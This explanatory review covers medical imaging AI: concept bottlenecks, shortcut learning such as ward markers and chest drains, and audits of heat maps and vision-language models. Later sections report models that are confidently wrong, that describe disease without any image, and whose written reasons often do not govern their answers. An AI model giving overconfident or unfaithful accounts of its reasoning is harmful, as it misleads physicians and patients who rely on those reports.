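Grote prefers a model that people understand reasonably well and that performs consistently across hospitals to one that excels in some conditions and fails badly in others. He accepts that this is partly a value judgement, and that better opaque models could change the comparison. Rudin proposes requiring companies that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then see how much accuracy, if any, the opaque model adds.

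### Whether a less accurate model can help patients more

Hatherley and colleagues argue that interpretability can be worth some loss of accuracy, because a tool benefits patients only through what physicians do with its results. Suppose a radiologist would overlook 100 cancers on her own. An opaque model flags 90 of them and an interpretable one flags 85. If she acts on 80% of the opaque model's correct flags, she finds 72 cancers. If she acts on 90% of the interpretable model's, she finds 76 or 77. She finds more cancers with the interpretable model as long as she acts on at least 85% of its correct flags.

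Research on "algorithm aversion" gives them some grounds for expecting a difference like this. It has found that people often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. This is most common when the users are experts, when they have seen the algorithm make a mistake and when they find it opaque. Hatherley and colleagues add that if enough physicians prefer interpretable tools, developers have reason to supply them, even if the preference is a prejudice.

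They also cite interviews in which some medical practitioners wanted software only to draw their attention to suspicious regions, and did not need it to be very accurate. This supports their view less than they suggest, since a pathologist who intends to judge each region herself may not need to know why the software marked it.

The percentages in the example are invented, and the argument depends on the real ones. A radiologist who accepts more correct flags because they come with explanations may also accept more false ones. Radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with a program that gave no reasons, so they benefited from it despite its opacity. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that a less accurate model may do better in some cases, and they do not want to ban opaque ones.

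Grote, who is sympathetic to interpretable models, points out that nobody had tested whether IAIA-BL's approach reduces diagnostic errors or gives developers better control over a model. He also cites research in which people had trouble noticing faults even in quite simple interpretable models, because they had too much information to take in.

### Findings that carry hidden information

A concept bottleneck is interpretable only to the extent that its findings match their labels. Developers often train the two stages together, using a setting, λ, to weight the accuracy of the findings against the accuracy of the final result. If λ is low, training can improve the final result by making the findings less accurate.

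A knee may have no bone spur but show another sign of severe arthritis that is not on the list of findings. Training may raise the bone spur rating for such knees to 0.6 because this makes the final score more accurate. The radiologist reads the rating as a possible spur, although it partly reflects the other sign. Researchers call this concept leakage. If she corrects the rating to 0, she also removes the information about the other sign, and the score may get worse.

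Koh and colleagues saw corrections fail in this way when they lowered λ from 1 to 0.01 for the knee X-rays. The ratings matched the true findings less well, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which uses the same knee and bird images, also warns that its results depend heavily on λ. Both papers set λ to 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds, so a buyer could not judge the risk of leakage from λ alone.

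One remedy is to train the second stage separately, on findings recorded by people, so that it cannot learn to use information hidden in the first stage's ratings. For the knees, this raised the error from 0.418 to 0.435, which was still no worse than the opaque model's. For the birds, it raised the share of wrong answers from 19.9% to 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for the opaque model. Preventing leakage can therefore bring back the loss of accuracy that Rudin hopes to avoid.

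Developers could also restrict each rating to yes or no. Three such ratings allow only eight combinations, which leaves little room for hidden information. But the model could no longer rate a spur as faint or doubtful.

### What counts as similar

IAIA-BL matches part of a mass to a spiculated example by measuring the similarity between two sets of 512 numbers from an opaque network. A radiologist will naturally assume that the model has responded to the spikes, but the two pieces of mammogram might be close on that measure because they have similar brightness or texture. Grote notes that deep-learning models, unlike people, tend to rely on texture more than shape.

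The display can also mislead her about location. It highlights a small area for each cell, but the cell's numbers depend on a much larger part of the image, because each layer of filters combines neighbouring positions from the layer before. The penalty for matches outside the marked margin makes irrelevant matches less likely, but it cannot guarantee that the model uses the margin as a radiologist would.

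Grote asks whether it really matters if developers build a map of important regions into a model's last layers or add it afterwards. It matters in one respect, because IAIA-BL cannot produce a result without its prototypes, whereas removing a post hoc heat map does not change the diagnosis. But he has a point about the layers before the prototype comparison, because the radiologist knows no more about them than about those of an ordinary opaque model.

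### The cost of labelling

Someone has to label the findings before a model can learn them. In the knee study, a concept bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the X-rays did as well as the opaque model trained on all of them. It needed roughly 9,100 images instead of 36,369, but each image required ten findings and a grade. That comes to about 100,000 judgements, compared with about 36,000 for the opaque model. Koh and colleagues suggest that the extra labels may be fairly cheap if a physician is already looking at the image. Needing fewer images could also be valuable where obtaining them is expensive or invasive.

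IAIA-BL needed detailed markings on only 30 images, but radiologists also had to draw a rectangle around every mass and classify its margin. One radiologist supplied all the margin labels. The model matched that radiologist's labels on 83% of the test images, but radiologists often disagree with each other on this task. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more work and expertise, but thinks a flawed model in a high-stakes decision is worse than the extra work.

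A concept bottleneck model cannot directly use a sign of disease that is missing from its list, so more labelling doesn't help if nobody knows which findings to label. Developers can add a second route from the image to the result, but then a physician who corrects a finding cannot be sure that the same information has stopped affecting the score through that route. Grote expects IAIA-BL's approach to work best where the diagnostic criteria are well understood. A program that estimates future cancer risk from a mammogram with no visible cancer is a much harder case, because radiologists have no complete list of findings to give it.

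## How hidden reasoning can mislead a diagnosis

The first version of IAIA-BL relied on medically irrelevant parts of the image. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature like this, which predicts the diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. A model that uses a shortcut can be right most of the time at one hospital and nearly useless at another, yet its results look the same on screen at both.

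### A model that reads the ward

Suppose hospital A trains a model on 1,000 chest X-rays to recognise pneumonia. Of these, 200 come from intensive care, where 80% of patients have pneumonia, and 800 come from outpatients, of whom 5% have it. Technicians in intensive care place a metal marker in the corner of every image. Pneumonia often appears as a faint haze, but the marker is bright and always the same shape, so the model soon learns to use it. Say the finished model uses only the marker, flagging every X-ray that has it.

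Hospital B then buys the model. The hospital has the same numbers of intensive care patients and outpatients and uses the same marker, but 20% of the patients in each group have pneumonia.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Pneumonia, not flagged | 40 | 160 |
| No pneumonia, flagged | 40 | 160 |
| No pneumonia, not flagged | 760 | 640 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 68% |
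| Sensitivity | 80% | 20% |
| Specificity | 95% | 80% |

Both hospitals have 200 patients with pneumonia, and the model flags 200 X-rays at each, so hospital B can't tell from the number of flags that the model is performing poorly. A program that never flagged anyone would be right 80% of the time at hospital B, which is more often than the model is.

The model at hospital A can mislead a physician by relying on the ward, even though physicians also take the ward into account, because she already knows which ward her patient is in. Before she looks at an X-ray from intensive care, the odds of pneumonia are 4 to 1. If she treats the flag as new evidence from the image, she multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, and gets 64 to 1, or 98%. The true chance is still 80%, because the flag only reflects the ward, which she had already taken into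 account. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment double-counted in a similar way.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Real models usually combine shortcuts with signs of disease, so they fail less completely. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

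A DenseNet-121 trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an area under the curve of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Much of the higher score came from telling the two hospitals apart. When tested on each hospital separately, the model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at any image, scored 0.861.

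Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were a strong cue, but the network did not need them. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 squares, an average of 36 could each identify the hospital on their own with at least 95% certainty.

To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

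| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | Area under the curve, same two hospitals | Area under the curve, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The model that performed best in its developers' own test performed worst in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a cue, though the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia. Models also do not always fail at a new site. Those trained on data from NIH or Mount Sinai alone did not do significantly worse in Indiana than on new patients from their own hospital.

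The danger exists even within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, with air in white. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

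### Drains, ink and race

Physicians treat many pneumothoraces with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. In the NIH collection, many of the X-rays labeled as pneumothorax show a drain already in place. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked two recent models about 150 X-rays with this label, and each model reported a drain in slightly more than half. Zech and colleagues warned that a model could learn to detect the drain, which is much easier to see than the edge of a lung. It might then miss a pneumothorax in the emergency department, where nobody has treated the patient yet.

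Developers of early COVID-19 models often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and the rest from another, so a model could separate the two groups by source rather than by signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues showed in 2021 that such models did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals and responded to features outside the lungs, such as lettering on the image.

Dermatologists often draw around a suspicious mole in ink, and in photographs this ink can mislead a program just as the ward marker can. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues compared pictures of the same moles with and without ink. A melanoma-detection program wrongly rated many more harmless moles as cancer when the ink was there, and cropping out the ink removed the effect.

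People can see some misleading cues in an image, such as ink, a drain or a marker, but they may miss others. Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans, which radiologists cannot do. The networks still could after the researchers badly degraded the images, and nobody could identify the feature responsible. This does not prove that diagnostic models use race, but it does mean that a model could learn a link between race and diagnosis from its training data without anyone seeing the cue in the image.

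### Answers that hardly depend on the image

Developers now know about drains and markers, but recent audits have found related faults in vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight openly available systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions. They kept each question the same but swapped the X-ray for another patient's. If the finding was in only one of the two X-rays, a system that had answered correctly should have changed its answer.

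LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to everything. Another system changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it didn't. Four systems did use the image, but changed only 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the finding changed. The last two, included for comparison, were language models that received no X-rays. One of these got 55.3% of the questions right, a higher score than two of the systems that had the images. It scored 91.8% on a set of 452 questions in which the finding was always present, because it almost always said yes when asked whether a finding was present. A benchmark made up of such questions would give it a high score, just as hospital A's records did for the model that read the ward.

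The four systems that used the image did beat this language model on questions that required an image, but they still scored well below physicians. On 200 cases, half with the finding and half without, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Other tests had similar results. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* reports that LLaVA-Rad, the most sensitive of six models, mentioned only 27% of nodules that CT scans had confirmed. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports that when the same model was asked about chest X-rays, 99.1% of its answers were the ones it would have given from the text alone. *CheXthought* (2026) reports that when several models were asked to interpret an X-ray but not given one, every model described disease every time. The request implied that there was an image, which may have prompted these answers.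 But one of Lotfinia's systems, Gemma-4-26B, declined to answer any question about a finding when it had no image.

The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* describes a study from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, in which models located disease less well after the researchers removed diagnostic information. The principal investigator suggested that the models may diagnose first and use the diagnosis to decide which area to highlight. If so, the highlighted area would be poor evidence for the diagnosis, though the diagnosis could still be right.

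Most of the models in these audits are fairly small and free to download. The results are a warning about the report-drafting software that companies are developing, but are less relevant to the single-purpose detectors that hospitals already use.

### Confident and wrong

A model's hidden reasoning can go wrong even when the model isn't using a shortcut. Two of the five models that Kale and Bajwa tested answered no for all 432 X-rays labeled as showing a pneumothorax. One wrote that the lungs were "well-expanded", and the other described the gap a pneumothorax would leave and wrote that it was absent. A third model with the same underlying network found 67% of the cases. In a second collection, where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, the two failing models also missed all 432 cases, including the 144 largest.

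Kale and Bajwa then looked at the numbers inside the failing models. A simple weighted sum of these numbers could pick out X-rays with a pneumothorax, so the models contained some of the relevant information, but it did not affect their answers. A physician reading the models' text would have had no hint of this. She would also have learned little from the models' confidence. One model, Qwen2.5-VL, averaged 97.6% confidence on a set of X-rays where it was right half the time.

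Lotfinia and colleagues found another form of the same weakness. They covered the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, then compared the correct answers that changed with those that stayed the same. Each of the four systems that used the image had been less confident, on average, in the answers that changed, which were the ones that depended on the marked region.

Larger commercial models are better, but still overconfident. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a test of 16 models on 200 cases that deducts points for confident mistakes. Radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000 and the best model scored 758, although the most accurate models nearly matched the radiologists in the number of correct diagnoses.

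### From the score to the patient

If the emergency department's tool has learned to detect drains, it could give the patient with chest pain and a small pneumothorax a score of 0.05 and show no flag, because she has no drain. The physician thinks a strained muscle is quite likely, and the missing flag seems to confirm it. Automation bias may make the physician look less carefully for the thin white line. If the physician misses it, the patient goes home with a condition that, Kale and Bajwa note, can kill within hours if untreated.

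Suppose instead that the physician sees the line and inserts a drain. Two days later the lung has expanded again, but the drain is still in place, and the tool gives the new X-ray a score of 0.95. A flag for pneumothorax is plausible in a patient who has just had one, so the physician may order a CT scan or leave the drain in longer than necessary.

In both cases the wrong result fits everything else the physician knows. This is typical of shortcuts, because a feature becomes a shortcut only if it tends to occur with the disease. At hospital B, the 160 patients the model falsely flags are all in intensive care, where a physician would readily believe a diagnosis of pneumonia and might start antibiotics. The 160 patients whose pneumonia the model misses are outpatients, in whom a physician may not expect it.

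False flags can burden patients even when they don't lead to treatment. In NDTV's *The Machine Can Read Scans, But It Can't Read Patients*, a radiation oncologist cites a study of a chest X-ray tool for tuberculosis at a hospital in Lima. The tool's sensitivity was 91% but its specificity was only 32%, so it flagged about two-thirds of the people who did not have the disease. Each of them needs a sputum test and another X-ray, and in India would also lose a day's wages. Nothing suggests that a shortcut caused the false flags in Lima, but false flags caused by a shortcut would burden patients in the same way.

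### How developers can look for shortcuts

External validation at hospital B would show that the model had a problem, but not that the ward marker was the cause. Validation at a third hospital with the same disease rates as hospital A would miss the problem, because the model would again score 92%. Reliance on chest drains is harder to detect because hospitals everywhere use them. Zech and colleagues point out that a model relying on common medical practice may do well at new hospitals and still be of little clinical use.

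Subgroup tests can find a shortcut without a second hospital. If the developers at hospital A had split their 1,000 X-rays by ward, they would have seen this:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 100% | 0% |
| Outpatients | 0% | 100% |

The model gives everyone on a ward the same answer, so it cannot be responding to pneumonia. But to discover this, someone has to think of splitting the images by ward, and the records have to show where each image came from. To run a similar check for drains, a person or a program would first have to go through the X-rays and note which patients had one, because the diagnosis labels do not include drains.

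Differences between patient groups can also mislead. When Lotfinia and colleagues covered the marked region, Gemma-4-26B changed 72% of its correct answers on X-rays taken from back to front, the usual method for patients who can stand. It changed only 21% on X-rays taken from front to back, mostly with portable machines at the bedside. The model may use the image less in sicker patients, but the two groups also had different findings, and the researchers did not adjust for that.

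Editing the image is the most direct test of what affects the output. If the developers at hospital A paint over the marker and the flag disappears, they know that the marker caused it. The swaps in Lotfinia's audit work on the same principle and need only a diagnosis label for each X-ray. Covering the region that shows the disease gives results that are harder to interpret. It changed between 6% and 34% of the correct answers of the systems that used the image. This doesn't prove that they relied mostly on other parts of the image, because two radiologists who read the same altered images changed only 13% and 38% of their own correct answers. Some evidence of disease often remains outside the covered area, and when two radiologists checked a sample of 120 marked regions, they judged only 58 and 47 accurate. Black rectangles are also rare in training images, so covering a region with one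 may change a model's answer for that reason alone.

Developers can only edit out a feature they suspect, so they also need people to study the images and the model's mistakes. Zech's team discovered the inverted colours this way. Heat maps may help with the search, but only if they accurately show what the model relied on. Experts' guesses about causes are not reliable enough to use alone. Two of Lotfinia's radiologists independently classified 22 cases, nearly all of them wrong answers, by likely cause and agreed on seven. A sensible audit would use experts to propose suspicious features and image edits to test them, then check at other hospitals whether removing the shortcut helped.

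### What a physician can see in one case

A developer can test a model on thousands of images with known diagnoses and rerun it as often as necessary, but a physician has only one image and one score. She may notice the ink around a mole, but she cannot tell whether the program responded to it. Even a correct flag doesn't show that the program recognized the disease, because hospital A's model was right about 160 patients with pneumonia without using any sign of it.

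Software could let a physician cover part of an image and run the model again, but one changed answer would be weak evidence that the model had relied on that part. In Lotfinia's audit, covering an area of the same size away from the marked region still changed 3% to 15% of correct answers in the vision-language models that used the image. She is better off looking for the finding herself and asking whether her patient resembles those in the validation study. For example, if a tool was tested mostly on patients who already had drains, she has good reason to give no weight to the absence of a flag in the emergency department.

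Unlike her, the hospital could test a tool before using it, by running it on stored X-rays with known diagnoses and comparing the results by ward, scanner and treatment. A failure as severe as the one at hospital B would show up quickly. Among 20 patients with pneumonia, a tool with a sensitivity of 80% should flag about 16, and one with a sensitivity of 20% about four. A small drop in sensitivity would be much harder to tell from chance, as in the breast screening clinic described earlier.

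## Do explanations show what the algorithm used?

Suppose the software at hospital A displays a heat map with every flag, and the colour lies over the lungs rather than the metal marker in the corner. A physician would probably conclude that the model had recognised pneumonia. She would be right only if the map shows which parts of the image the model used, and a map can look medically sensible without showing that.

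Grad-CAM is the most common way to make such maps. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers 127 studies. Of the 47 that described an explanation method, 31 used Grad-CAM.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Near the end of its calculation, an image network has a stack of small maps, each recording where one pattern occurs in the image. DenseNet-121 has 1,024 of them. For an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, each map has 7 by 7 cells, and the averages of the maps are the 1,024 numbers that go into the final weighted sum. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use these maps to show which areas raised the score for a chosen diagnosis:

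1. Calculus gives the gradient for every cell, which is how fast the diagnosis's total, z, would rise if that cell's value rose slightly.
2. The average gradient over all the cells of a map becomes that map's weight.
3. The software multiplies each map by its weight and adds the maps together, cell by cell.
4. It sets negative cells to zero, stretches the result to the size of the image and colours it.

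If A₁, A₂ and so on are the maps and N is the number of cells in each,

weight of map k: wₖ = (1/N) × (sum of ∂z/∂Aₖ over all cells)

heat map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Here is the calculation for two maps of four cells, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Map 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 × map 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
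| −0.2 × map 2 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Heat map | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The heatmap no longer shows the evidence against the diagnosis. The top right cell counted against it more than the top left cell counted for it, but the physician sees colour in the top left and nothing in the top right. She cannot tell whether a blank area was irrelevant or lowered the score. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because in an ordinary photograph they probably belong to other objects, such as the dog when the question is about the cat. In an X-ray, a physician may want to see the evidence against a diagnosis. For example, lung vessels beyond a suspicious white line suggest that the line is not the edge of a collapsed lung.

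Grad-CAM has an advantage over the imitation models that Rudin criticises because it uses the network's own numbers. In DenseNet-121, the cells in the "Sum" row add up to z, apart from a fixed amount, so before the last step the map shows exactly how much each location contributes to the total (0.7 in the example). After the last step, the visible cells add up to 1.5 instead. In networks with more layers after the maps, the weights are only an approximation.

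Even an exact breakdown shows which parts of the image the score came from without explaining why they affected it. It doesn't show how the earlier layers turned pixels into patterns. If the colour covers the top of the left lung, the network may have responded to the edge of the lung, a rib or a chest drain. The maps are also coarse. A typical Grad-CAM map has 14 by 14 cells, and an X-ray is often about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square with sides of about 140 pixels, large enough to contain both a drain and the edge of a lung.

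### Whether the map depends on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran an early, basic test of faithfulness. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and redrew the heat map after each step. Random weights contain nothing the network learned, so a map that explains the network should change completely.

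Grad-CAM and maps of the plain gradient for each pixel both passed. Two other methods, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same picture throughout. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. On a chest X-ray, a map that traces the ribs and the heart would look convincing whatever the model had learned.

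Passing this check is only weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent them. Failing it is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images and the task. When a picture contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backprop highlighted the right object and passed.

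### Whether the map marks the disease

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) examined these questions in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They tested eight heat map methods on two collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of each pneumothorax and one with boxes around each pneumonia. In the scores below, a map that marked every diseased pixel and no others would get a 1.

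| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best heat map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| The same average area for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| A network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row reflects worst on heat maps. Arun and colleagues averaged the marked areas from their training and validation images and used the resulting blurred shape for every patient. This shape doesn't depend on the patient or the model, yet XRAI was the only heat map method that clearly beat it.

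XRAI, in turn, failed the random-weights check on both collections. The method that was best at finding the disease was therefore not sensitive enough to what the network had learned, so marking the right spot is not proof of faithfulness. (Guided Backprop passed here, contrary to the 2018 result.)

Arun and colleagues also trained the same network twice and compared the two sets of pneumothorax maps, on a scale where identical maps score 1. XRAI's maps scored 0.64 and the worst method's maps scored 0.18, while two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.98. Two networks can learn to use different features, and faithful maps of them should then differ, so the lower scores are weaker evidence against the maps than they seem. But a physician would be surprised if a routine retraining moved the colour to another part of the lung.

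*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten findings, and three others did the same task independently to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but in the preprint its brightest point fell inside the outline 29% less often than the point the second group of radiologists chose. It did worst on lung lesions, and generally did worse on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. On consolidation and atelectasis, its marked areas overlapped the outlines better than the second group's did.

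The model detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.97, but the brightest point on the Grad-CAM map lay on a device in only 36% of cases. Either the model used something other than the device, or Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues explain that this kind of test cannot show which. A map will miss the disease if it accurately shows that the model relied on a shortcut, or if it misrepresents a model that works properly. In the second case, a hospital might reject a good model because its map was wrong.

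Researchers still often judge maps by whether they look right. For *PulmoX-Net*, a recent chest X-ray model, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and rated their plausibility at an average of 4.39 out of 5, though they noticed attention to artefacts in nine. All 100 maps came from cases the model got right, and the review measured only whether the colour lay where a clinician would expect it.

### Removing what the map marks

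A more direct test is to remove the parts of the image that a map marks as important and see whether the model's confidence falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, did this for seven heat map methods on a breast MRI model. The model is a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides the image into patches and calculates how much each patch should influence the others. They removed patches in steps of 5%, starting with the brightest on the map, and plotted the model's confidence as they went. If a map is faithful, confidence drops early, so the area under the curve is small.

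There are several ways to remove a patch, and the table shows how much the choice matters. Lower numbers are better.

| Order of removal | Painted black | Painted in the scan's darkest shade | Left out of the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

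When patches are blacked out, the best methods look hardly better than a random order. The black was far darker than anything in a real scan, so the model's confidence probably fell because the image looked unnatural, regardless of which patches were covered. Leaving patches out of the calculation avoids this problem, and Grad-CAM then does much better than a random order. HiResCAM does worse than Grad-CAM on this model, although its developers designed it to be more faithful.

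Poolpol and colleagues also found that most of the maps tied to a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion in a malignant case, although their scores differed considerably. A radiologist looking at the maps would have had little reason to prefer the more faithful ones. The model was right only 57% of the time, and the maps might rank differently for a more accurate model.

Heat maps from vision-language models have done worse. They usually show attention, the numbers that set how much each patch of the image contributes to the next step of the calculation. *Attention Without Grounding* compared attention with each patch's effect on the answer, which the researchers measured by covering each of 256 patches in turn and recording how much the answer's lead over the alternative shrank. If attention matched these effects, the correlation would be close to 1. It was between −0.05 and −0.17 for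 three versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model, and about +0.06 on a second collection of X-rays. Correlations this close to zero mean that attention reveals almost nothing about which patches affected the answer.

Attention was not reliably concentrated on the disease either. In the basic version of MedGemma, the areas of highest attention covered 3.7% of the radiologists' boxes, and between 4.2% and 5.2% of boxes placed elsewhere on the same X-rays. The researchers covered patches with mid-grey, which raises the same doubt as Poolpol's black patches. However, they report that no other fill they tried made the correlation positive.

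The researchers conclude that these models' maps are at fault, not the tests, because Grad-CAM maps of two ordinary chest X-ray networks passed. But the difference between Grad-CAM and attention maps is smaller than this suggests. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 put 21% of its colour inside the radiologists' outlines, as did the best attention maps. When the researchers restored the image patch by patch, DenseNet scored 0.690 using Grad-CAM's order and 0.666 using a random order, a small but real gain. Grad-CAM probably carries some information about single-purpose detectors, but the case against attention maps rests mainly on the results of covering patches.

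### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

Developers hope that heat maps will expose shortcuts such as the ward marker. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting shortcuts in training images. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. They counted a network as relying on a planted signal if adding the signal to other images switched more than 85% of its answers to the category paired with that signal in training.

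The heat map methods tested could reveal the tag to someone who knew to look for it and had an image that contained it. They were much less effective with a blurred background, which has no distinct shape to notice. On images without the planted signal, the explanations did not show conclusively whether a network relied on it. The same problem arises for the patient with chest pain and no drain. If the model needs a drain to recognise a pneumothorax, a heat map of her X-ray has no drain to mark.

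The maps also highlighted planted signals in networks that did not depend on them. The study did not test Grad-CAM, so its rate of such false alarms could be different.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw either a heat map, the training images that had most influenced the result, how much the result depended on named concepts, or no explanation. None of the explanations helped participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts. Only the named concepts helped those who had been warned, and only when the shortcuts were visible. Dog photographs are easier to judge than X-rays, so physicians would probably not do better without a warning.

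*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. But it scores the explanation methods themselves, and a person looking at a map may not see the information that a calculation can extract from it.

### Written reasons

Vision-language models can also explain their answers in words. They generate all their text one word or part of a word at a time, based on the image and the text so far, so reasons written after the answer cannot have caused it. Reasons written before the answer can influence it, but the model may also base the answer on something it never mentions.

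Developers increasingly train models to write the reasons first. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a model from the chip company NVIDIA in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*. Its intermediate steps follow a radiologist's workflow and refer to visible evidence. They want it to learn how experts reason, "not just what they conclude". This training should make the model's explanations easier to check, but it also teaches the model what radiologists usually write alongside a diagnosis. A model that diagnosed a collapsed lung only by recognising a chest drain could therefore still describe the lung's edge.

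One way to test whether an explanation shows what the algorithm used is to plant a cue and see whether the explanation mentions it. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Moll and colleagues gave chest X-ray models a fake opinion attributed to a radiologist, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image. Cues in the text changed the models' explanations more than cues in the image did, and accurate answers did not necessarily come with good explanations.

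Bhowal and colleagues had LLaVA-Med and MedGemma explain their answers to yes-or-no questions about X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. They then changed one clinical detail in each explanation, such as whether a finding was present, so that it supported the opposite answer. If a model bases its answer on its written explanation, the answer should change too.

| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
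| Answer followed the edit when presented as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Answer followed the edit when inserted as the model's own words | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Answer changed after mere rewording | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The middle row is the better test, because the model continues from the altered text as if it had just written it. Most answers followed the altered reasons, so the reasons did influence the answers. But more than a quarter of LLaVA-Med's answers and more than a third of MedGemma's did not follow them. Swapping left and right had the least effect in both models. That is worrying in radiology, because a mistake about the side can lead a doctor to put a drain into the wrong lung.

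A rationale is faithful only if it is based on the image and the answer is based on the rationale. Editing the text tests only the second condition, so a high score here doesn't mean that the reasons came from the image. LLaVA-Med scored 73.5%, although it answered yes to everything in Lotfinia's audit. When Bhowal and colleagues replaced the image with plain grey, both models followed the edited text even more.

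The connection from image to text is often weak. *S-Chain* (2025), which studies step-by-step medical reasoning, gave models the position of the relevant region as written coordinates. The models often named the right anatomy but made little use of the coordinates, and their reasoning was incomplete or invented. The paper proposes a training method that links the words to the marked part of the image. Larger commercial models may do better on both connections, but a buyer would need to see such tests, not just well-written reports.

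### What an imperfect explanation is good for

A physician who can confirm a finding by looking at the image does not need an accurate explanation of why the algorithm flagged it. A roughly correct map may still save her time, particularly when the image is large and the finding is faint.

This defence treats the map as a pointer to the disease, and Arun's results show that there are better pointers. A network trained to outline the disease beat every heat map method on both collections. It needs images on which someone has marked the disease, which takes time and money, whereas Grad-CAM needs only the finished classifier. It would be reasonable to expect a company selling a product for a few specific findings to pay for the markings. A pointer also doesn't help rule a disease out, because an uncoloured area may contain a finding the model missed.

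The case for using explanations in development is stronger, and even critics accept it. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that post hoc explanations are either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness and should not be a basis for users' trust, but they agree that explanations are useful for debugging. The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi fears that explanations make physicians trust wrong advice, but according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she recommends using them to audit systems for flaws and biases.

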